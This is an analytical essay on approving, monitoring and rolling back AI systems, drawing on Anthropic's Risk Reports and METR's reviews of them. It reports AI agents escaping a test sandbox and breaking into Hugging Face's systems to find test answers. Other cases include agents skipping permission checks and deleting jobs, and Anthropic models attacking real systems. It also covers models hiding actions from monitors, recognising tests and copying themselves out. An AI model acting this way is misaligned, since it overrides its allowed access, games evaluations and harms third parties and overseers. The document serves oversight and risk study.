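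The simplest way to use more computing power is to try the same task repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts will probably succeed at least once in ten attempts. If the user can tell which attempt worked, a test that allowed one attempt per task will have understated what the user can do with the model.

A developer's assessment of a model's risk can change within weeks. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had this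 evidence before release, so it could still strengthen its safeguards first.

### Attackers and suppliers

Attackers can improve even when the company's own system has not changed. They share ways around safeguards and can use other companies' models to prepare an attack. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. A company that approved its defences on the assumption that attacks need constant human attention may have to reassess them.

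A supplier's update can change a safeguard as well as a model. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's filters blocked far fewer requests than the previous version's. A company that moved its product to Fable 5.2 would have had a different safeguard from the one it approved, though not necessarily a weaker one.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected similar concerns for NIST from 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts. Participants said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features against company policy before anyone uses them. This is good evidence that the problem is familiar, but it does not show how often an update makes an approved system unsafe.

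### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages.

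The models got out of that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI had not instructed them to target Hugging Face. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet in a way OpenAI had not allowed. | Around this time, an internal team observes some of the activity. |
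| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert that staff trace to a cybersecurity test. | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have compromised an internal service. | OpenAI takes the service offline and adds restrictions. Tests resume on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the internet. | OpenAI does not detect this at the time. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion, and discloses it on 16 July. |
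| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert. | OpenAI investigates, and on 20 July it links the activity to Hugging Face. |

With the usual safeguards off, the test's safety depended heavily on the isolation of the environment. OpenAI says that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". When it resumed the tests, it had already received six weeks of signs that this understanding was out of date. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It adds that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication with one another. Staff fixed the faults they found, but the faults did not prompt them to reconsider whether the environment was safe enough for the test.

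OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests can fall more than 100-fold when the models run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. If so, the incident is weak evidence about the risk from ChatGPT itself, but a safety verdict on a model in one setup may also be badly wrong for the same model in another.

One security lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". Production environments change quickly, and an error or several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap. OpenAI recommends that companies continuously use AI agents to attack their own environments and check that their protections still hold.

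In the incident, Hugging Face faced a new kind of attacker. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, so earlier security reviews could not have drawn on experience of such an attack.

### What deployers cannot see

OpenAI could at least inspect its own models and records, but a deployer usually approves a system built on somebody else's model. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) explains that suppliers often don't provide details of how they built a model and evaluated its risks. The deployer may have only documentation, white papers and public benchmark scores, which it may have to gather from several places. The deployer also adds risks through its instructions to the model and any data it uses to adapt it, and the supplier has probably never tested the model with those instructions and data.

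Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it to them. Deployers may not know either, because employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts.

If the supplier then updates the model, the deployer's original evidence may no longer apply. Suppose an update to the assistant's model doubles the rate of harmful answers to one in 5,000 and changes their style so that the filter catches only 60% of them. The residual risk would rise to €1.6 million a year. A quick check before the switch could easily miss this, because 10,000 test answers would contain about two harmful ones instead of one. The company would learn more by running a smaller set of deliberately difficult questions on both versions.

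Some of the best survey evidence on organizations that deploy AI comes from hospitals. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* covers hospitals that use machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI.

| What hospitals did | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked the accuracy of all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
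| Evaluated and monitored models after introducing them | Not given | 58.1% |

The trend is encouraging, but in 2024 more than four in ten of these hospitals did not monitor their models in use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that most of those that did could not continuously detect drift, a gradual change in inputs or performance. The figures may also overstate how well hospitals monitor risk, because a hospital that checked most of its models could have left its riskiest one unchecked. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced health systems evaluate their models more often than rural hospitals and those serving the most deprived communities. Patients who have the fewest alternatives for care may therefore depend on the models that are evaluated least often.

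Suppliers seem to influence which hospitals adopt AI. Hospitals that contracted with a leading vendor of electronic records were about 21 percentage points more likely to use machine learning. The survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* distinguishes between AI from the records vendor, another company and the hospital itself. A hospital can expect to know fully how a model was developed only if it developed the model itself.

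A deployer can ask for notice of updates, the right to stay on an old version for a time, and the results of the supplier's risk tests. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers pass on risk information that their customers could not assess themselves. It also advises treating a supplier that hinders this work as a sign of increased risk. This advice is sensible, but a small company has little power to make a large developer answer its questions.

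Outside auditors could examine a model once on behalf of many customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends ongoing assessment, because new products, uses and agent software keep changing these systems. It also warns that outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need. Even a good audit of the model would not cover what each customer has built around it.

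### Operating limits

A company can limit its approval of a system to stated conditions. For the assistant, these might be adult users, no questions about medicines, no access to accounts and a particular version of the model. The company could also cap use at 5 million answers a year, the volume at which the filtered assistant would reach the €1 million limit.

To enforce these limits, the company needs to know who is using the system, what they ask, and which tools and version are in use. Software can enforce a limit before any harm occurs, while a limit that exists only in a policy document has no effect until someone notices a breach. Lorica recommends enforcing permissions outside the model, separating permission to read from permission to write, and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions. Most of these controls would be unnecessary for a system that only reads data and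 whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct.

Operating limits don't catch changes that happen within them, such as a new way around the filter. They can also fail, as the isolation of OpenAI's test environment did. Van Lier and colleagues describe a related problem with robots that keep learning. A robot's intended purpose limits where it works, but its designers cannot fully anticipate what it will learn there.

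### Staged release

A company can release a system to a small group first and expand access if nothing goes wrong. This works only if the trial is large enough for problems to appear. Offering the assistant to 1% of users for a month will produce about 1,700 answers. Even if the true rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000, ten times the estimate, the chance that at least one gets past the filter during the trial is only about 28%.

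The answers the filter blocks are more informative. At the same rate, the filter has about a 74% chance of catching at least one harmful answer, so reviewing blocked answers could warn the company before anyone is harmed. But a single case would not establish that the rate was too high.

A month-long trial gives warning of immediate harms, but it is too short to reveal dependence or isolation that builds up over a year. The first users may also be more careful than later ones. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who pointed out that the stakes depend on whether the users are, for example, children or doctors.

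The Hugging Face incident happened before release, so a gradual release could not have prevented it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and external use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.

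### Monitoring and triggers for reassessment

Monitoring shows whether the assumptions behind an approval still hold, provided the company has decided which results will trigger a new assessment. Participants in the NIST workshops called for performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" for this purpose. With a more general promise, like OpenAI's commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, the company must decide each time whether the evidence is strong enough.

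Suppose the assistant's residual harm triples from 40 harmful answers a year to 120, and users report a quarter of them. Average reports rise from 0.83 to 2.5 a month. The company has to choose how many reports in one month will trigger a reassessment.

| Trigger | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice that harm has tripled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reports in a month | About 19 months | About 2 months |
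| 4 reports in a month | About 8 years | About 4 months |

Detecting the tripled harm two months sooner seems worth a false alarm every year and a half, since that harm costs €100,000 a month. Detection would take longer if users took weeks to realize that an answer had harmed them.

The company could get an earlier warning by counting questions about medicines, which would rise before the injuries did. But it can watch only for changes it has thought of. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that only one of the twelve developers they studied, Meta, committed to looking for new kinds of risk after deployment.

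Some failures can't be counted through monitoring. Rao and colleagues note that the correct answers needed to check a system are often late, expensive or unavailable, as when a bank can't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. Monitoring can also infringe users' privacy, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored.

A trigger also needs a specified response. According to the Future of Life Institute's June summary, OpenAI's framework required a halt to development for a model at the Critical level. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September, its announcement described stronger safeguards for release. The two are compatible if the halt applies only until the safeguards are ready, but a trigger gives much less protection if the company can choose the response after the trigger is met.

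### Incident reporting

An incident report depends on someone noticing harm, connecting it to an AI system and telling others. It usually comes after the damage, but it can reveal things no single organization could have seen alone. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and contacted Hugging Face, which had already found that someone had taken two of them. This helped the companies realize they were probably investigating the same incident.

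Rao and colleagues report that organizations have little incentive to disclose incidents and are unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Much incident monitoring currently depends on news coverage, which favours dramatic events. A chatbot could make thousands of people slightly worse informed without any of them noticing anything to report.

Legal definitions can leave further gaps. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the incident as an example of the danger. The bill would require developers to report only certain events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face incident began in a structured test, so the rule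 might not have covered it. A rule limited to severe events would also miss early warnings like the alert of 27 June.

### Rollback

A company can return a system to an earlier version or setting, or switch it off. To do either, it needs convincing evidence that something is wrong, someone with the authority to act, and a working alternative. The technical step can be fast. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction.

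Deciding to stop and finding every running copy can take much longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family by 23 July, three days after it linked the tests to Hugging Face. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. A deployer may also find that the supplier has withdrawn the old version, or that the staff who did the work before the AI system have left.

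Rollback can reverse a bad update or remove an unwise permission. It helps much less when users have changed or attackers have found a new method, because the earlier version may be just as vulnerable. It also cannot undo an injury or recover data that someone has already copied.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot undo the release because other people hold copies. They can remove safeguards, retrain the model or connect it to new tools. The developer also loses most of its ability to monitor use. Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of open-weight models among those that are hard to track. One workshop participant warned that people can adapt models to generate child sexual abuse material, and that many organizations do not monitor for this.

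Suppose there is a 10% chance that, a year after release, someone discovers a technique that raises a model's harm from €0.4 million to €4 million a year. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and withdraws it within a month of the discovery, the model causes about €330,000 of harm in that month. If the weights are public and people use them for another four years, the harm is €16 million. Multiplying by the 10% chance gives an expected harm of about €33,000 in the first case and €1.6 million in the second, although the two releases looked equally safe on the first day. The developer of an open model therefore has to judge the risk over the model's whole useful life, including what better tools and techniques will make possible.

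Open weights also have advantages for deployers and defenders. A supplier cannot change a downloaded copy without the deployer's consent, and the deployer can examine it more closely. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to investigate the July intrusion. These are good reasons to publish some models, but they don't make it easier to reverse a mistaken release.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can reduce the uncertainty by offering the model only on its own servers for several months. That would show how people use the model with its safeguards in place, but not what they could do after removing them. The developer would have to test that itself before publication, by retraining the model as a capable attacker might.

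## Combining the risks and justifying approval

Accepting each risk separately does not settle whether the total is acceptable. Suppose a developer finds ten ways in which its model could cause a serious incident, each with a 1% chance a year. It accepts all ten, because 1% is its limit for a single risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident in a year is almost 10%:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

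To keep the total at 1%, the developer would have to hold each risk to about 0.1%.

The risks may not be independent. If ten incidents each had a 1% chance of happening in a given year, but shared one cause and always happened together, the chance of at least one incident would be only 1% a year, but all ten would happen that year. If no two could happen in the same year, the chance would be 10%. A developer that doesn't know how its risks are related can conclude only that the chance is between 1% and 10%. The way a team divides up its list also matters. If it splits one 2% risk into two 1% risks, both pass the limit for a single risk, even though the total risk hasn't changed.

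### Adding up unlike harms

The calculation above treats all ten incidents as equally bad. When they differ, a company can use a weighted sum, which multiplies each harm by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the assistant in the worked example causes €400,000 of financial harm a year and exposes the personal data of 200 people. If the company counts each exposure as €400, the sum an EU court once awarded for an unlawful data transfer, the total is €480,000, which is below its €1 million limit. If it counts each exposure as €4,000, the total is €1.2 million, which is above the limit. The total reaches the limit at €3,000 per exposure, and testing the assistant cannot determine which weight is right.

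A weighted sum also lets a reduction in one harm offset an increase in another. If exposing one person's data counts as €400, the company could cut financial losses by €100,000, expose another 250 people's data, and report the same total, although different people would be worse off.

A model of interactions estimates how one failure changes the chance of the next. The total risk can be much higher than separate assessments suggest if failures tend to happen together, as when two filters miss the same requests.

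Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* recounts a real case of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in August. An employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the new agents it started to skip permission checks. Staff noticed because the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. Someone who had assessed the monitoring gap, the old instructions and the sensitive computers separately could have found each tolerable. But ten risks can combine in 1,013 ways, counting every group of two or more. Companies have data on almost none of these combinations, and a model of interactions can cover only the few that someone has thought of.

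A veto rule sets a separate limit for each harm and fails any system that exceeds one of them, however well it does on the rest. It doesn't require weighting the harms or modelling how they interact, and it suits harms that no benefit should offset. However, it misses cases where many risks just under their limits add up, and it still needs a measure for every harm, including those that lack one, such as manipulation. It also rejects many good systems when tests are unreliable. If each of ten tests has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a good system, about 40% of good systems will fail at least one, and managers will soon press for looser limits.

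A mixture of methods is probably the most workable. A company can add up the harms that are measured in the same unit and keep vetoes for the gravest ones. Some harms will fit neither method, and for those somebody has to make a judgement and sign it.

### Benefits and the people who bear the harm

A company may reasonably accept more risk from a system that finds cancers than from one that writes greeting cards. Suppose the assistant saves its users an average of €1.50 per answer, or €3 million a year over 2 million answers. Subtracting the €400,000 of harm leaves a net benefit of €2.6 million. But the savings are small and spread across all the answers, while 40 people lose €10,000 each.

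Economists would call the assistant an efficient change because the people who gain from it could compensate the 40 who lose and still come out ahead. It counts as efficient even if nobody pays them, but the case for release is much stronger if the company does. The company cannot compensate people who die, and it cannot pay anyone after a catastrophe that also destroys the company.

The benefit of releasing a model now is only what the developer would lose by waiting. If the developer could have a much better safeguard ready in three months, releasing now gains three months of use, not the model's lifetime benefits. The developer can often release first and add the better safeguard later, but not if the harm in those three months could be irreversible.

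Anthropic's policy requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February has a section on this, as does the August report. According to Mowshowitz, the benefits claimed in the August report include supporting state safety laws, publishing information about risks, delaying the wide release of a powerful model, and showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. Anthropic also acknowledges a downside, that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, for example when others copy its methods or train on its models' output. It concludes that continuing its work passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz gives credit for some of the claimed benefits but says Anthropic cannot be objective about them.

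Another problem with this argument is that most of the listed benefits come from having Anthropic among the leading developers and hardly depend on which model it releases next. The same list would support almost any release, so it is little help in deciding whether to release a particular model. The argument also does not change the fact that customers and shareholders receive much of the gain, while people who have never used the model share the risk of catastrophe.

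### Who signs

In an ordinary company, the manager responsible for a product usually proposes to accept its residual risk. Specialists in security, privacy and law review the parts in their fields, and a risk team checks the estimate. Larger risks need approval from someone more senior. A head of product might have authority to accept up to €250,000 of expected harm a year, and a chief risk officer up to €1 million, with anything higher going to the board. The assistant's expected harm is €400,000 a year, so the chief risk officer would have to approve it. These limits have to apply to the total, because otherwise the head of product could register the assistant as two products with €200,000 each and approve both.

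A useful approval records the version of the system, the conditions of use, the evidence and an expiry date. It also names someone who can withdraw it. The reviewers should not report to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Trust has been able to request an outside review since April 2026. It did not request one for the August report.

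Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff does the first review and recommends a decision to the company's leadership. The leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. It also requires one before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

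In all three companies, the people who run the business normally decide on approval, with the board as a backstop. The companies differ more in what they assess. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly assess one model at a time, while Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its deployed models and some internal ones together. That gives Anthropic a better chance of noticing failures that combine across models.

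### Building a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons for an approval so that someone else can examine them. Its authors work through these steps:

1. Describe the system, its users and its setting.
2. State the main claim in terms that evidence could contradict.
3. Divide it into smaller claims that together would establish it.
4. Attach evidence to each smaller claim.
5. Write down the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims.
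6. Look for reasons why the argument might be wrong, and answer or record each one.
7. Give the case to someone who did not write it.

A short one for the assistant might look like this.

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Version 3 of the assistant, offered to adults and without access to accounts, causes at most €1 million of expected harm a year. |
| Argument | Expected harm equals the number of answers × the share that are harmful × the cost of each × the share the filter misses. |
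| Evidence | Logs show 2 million answers a year. Reviewers found 10 harmful answers in 100,000. The filter stopped 80 of 100 harmful test answers. Past complaints give an average cost of €10,000. |
| Assumptions | People will go on asking the same kinds of questions. The test answers resemble real ones. Reviewers recognize harm when they see it. |

These figures give an expected harm of €400,000. But the true rate of harmful answers could be about 18 in 100,000 rather than the 10 observed, and the filter's true catch rate could be as low as 71%. If both were that bad, the harm would be about €1.07 million, just over the limit. Both are unlikely to be that bad at once, so a reviewer might still accept the case. A reviewer who has doubts can ask for a larger sample of answers. Because the assumptions are written down, reviewers can also tell when the case no longer holds. For example, if people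 start asking about medicines, the first assumption is false regardless of the test results.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized this method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not, so they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. A safety case also cannot address a hazard that its writers have not identified, so it can seem complete and persuasive yet omit the hazard that later causes harm.

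The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had both faults. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that led to the fire.

Defenders of safety cases reply that one bad case does not discredit the method. Haddon-Cave himself recommended shorter, clearer safety cases, renamed "risk cases". Some engineers now require authors to list "defeaters", specific facts that would overturn the argument, and to have a critic look for more. Defenders add that the alternatives can also miss hazards, since a checklist or a fixed set of tests covers only those its designers knew about.

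A determined critic can correct a one-sided selection of evidence in a safety case but may be no better than its authors at imagining a new kind of failure. Safety margins, limited release and monitoring offer some protection against failures nobody imagined, so a safety case that relies on its list of hazards being complete should count for less than one that allows for omissions.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

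Anthropic's series of Risk Reports is the fullest current example of a published argument for approval. In the trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of AI systems contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

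| Threat | Verdict in August | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Up from "very low" in February |
| Automated research and development | Low | Anthropic is less confident than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Low, but not negligible | Anthropic also changed its February verdict from "very low" to "low" |

Anthropic revised the February verdict on weapons because of a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The conversations were labeled as internal use, so they bypassed the filters, and about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's main worry is that there may be other gaps like it. Tests of how well a filter resists attack would not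 have found this gap, because the mistake was assuming the filter was on.

The section on weapons also contains some of the few probabilities in the report. For a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts it at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or it escapes, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Ten such groups would produce Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

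The top of that range is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so 0.2% would mean tens of billions. The estimate covers the whole threat rather than Claude's contribution to it, but it shows that a risk people call unlikely can still be large. Mowshowitz thinks several inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release.

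### The argument about misalignment

Anthropic's reasoning about misalignment resembles a safety case. It defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and divides misalignment into three kinds. For each kind:

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The next table lists the main judgements in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across many situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in particular ones.

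| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The formula needs numbers, but the table gives likelihoods in words, which readers can correctly interpret in very different ways. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 0.1% chance of pervasive misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean a 70% chance that safeguards would stop it. That leaves a 0.03% chance that pervasive misalignment exists and safeguards fail to stop it. Another reader might take the same words to mean 5% and 50%, which leaves a 2.5% chance, more than 80 times as high.

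The judgements also depend on one another. Several assume that the models are bad at acting covertly, because they reason poorly without writing their thoughts down and disguise their actions clumsily. Anthropic accepts that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. The British AI Security Institute later found that GPT-6 Astra can solve hard problems without written working, which suggests that the assumption may not remain true, at least for OpenAI's models.

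Anthropic lists four main uncertainties. Its models might be better at covert action than it believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognize tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be unusually harmful and hard to find. Its monitoring is also limited. People read only about 50 suspicious sequences of actions a week. An automated second stage, which removes false alarms before they reach those people, discarded most of the real problems in two of Anthropic's own tests.

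Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents fell outside the argument, which did not deal directly with cyberattacks. Choosing the more cautious rating was right, but it also suggests that the rating did not depend on the argument alone.

Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk "medium" and disputes that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic examines eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company, and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that if the company designed its defences around those eight routes, ruling them out gives little reason to think a ninth is unlikely. Leveson makes the same point about unknown hazards, and the cybersecurity incidents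 support it.

They also cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to notice problems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and has added tests for this behaviour.

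Anthropic has kept the verdict at "low" for its later models. Its *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 both refer to the August report. In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the same verdict for Mythos 5.2.

### What outside reviewers disputed

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed both 2026 reports. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. By then, Anthropic's models had passed most of the company's tests of independent work, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

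The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. Five first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and said that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. One never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result downward.

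METR also found a gap in the logic. AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report.

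The dispute over the August report concerns its estimate of the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. Anthropic describes the doubling as an early warning, well short of the runaway progress it fears. In the public version of the report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double.

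The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

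In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A companion study, reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's current progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase.

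Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Anthropic reported in September that its measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI, but later said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It then decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected.

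A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must then get an outside review whenever it redacts a report heavily, and its commitments about competitors apply. A range from 1.3 to 3 cannot show whether the true value is above or below 2, so the outcome depends on what Anthropic does when it is unsure. In 2025, it took precautions as if a model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. It has not done the same here, and the policy does not specify how strong the evidence of a doubling has to be.

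### What a reviewer needs

An AI company decides what an outside reviewer can see and publish. These terms differed across METR's three reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | What Anthropic could withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated research, February report | Survey questions, a private supplement and answers to their questions | It could veto publication. It made no redactions. |
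| Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | It could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions. |
| Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive other internal data | It could redact non-public information, and the reviewers could disclose that it had. |

The misalignment review is the weakest check of the three. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and expect better access in future. A reviewer who has only the company's report can find faults in its reasoning but cannot discover an incident the company left out.

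More access came with more secrecy in the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason given the study's subject, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

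Anthropic's policy sensibly bars reviewing organizations from having a financial interest in Anthropic, requires the Trust to approve the choice of reviewer, and requires the reviewer to comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Other developers have also allowed some access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside the companies.

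Government testers can contribute skills and intelligence that private reviewers lack. In Mowshowitz's reading of the August report, the AI Security Institute finds new ways around Anthropic's filters much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources do. The institute's test also showed Mythos 5 attacking real organizations. But the test exposed those organizations to harm, so testers need their own approval criteria. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was the institute's standard practice for such tests but no longer is.

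Even with full access, a reviewer could not say whether the risk is acceptable unless the company or a regulator had set a limit. METR could show that an answer of "below 50%" does not establish a very low risk, because that reasoning fails on any sensible meaning of "very low". It could also agree that the risk is "low". But suppose METR and Anthropic both put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.3%. Anthropic could go ahead under a limit of 1% but not under a limit of 0.1%. It has published neither limit, so agreeing that the risk is "low" does not settle whether it is acceptable. When Mowshowitz prefers "medium", it is also hard to tell whether the disagreement is about the danger or the word.

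### Doubts among staff

Employees have the best access to their company's models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far stronger than their public ones, and the stronger models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

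The report gives no number for "many", and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But employees often own shares in their company and would gain from a successful release, so their doubts go against their own interests. The report does not contradict the August verdict of "low", which covered models as they stood in July, but it is a reason not to extend that verdict to their successors.

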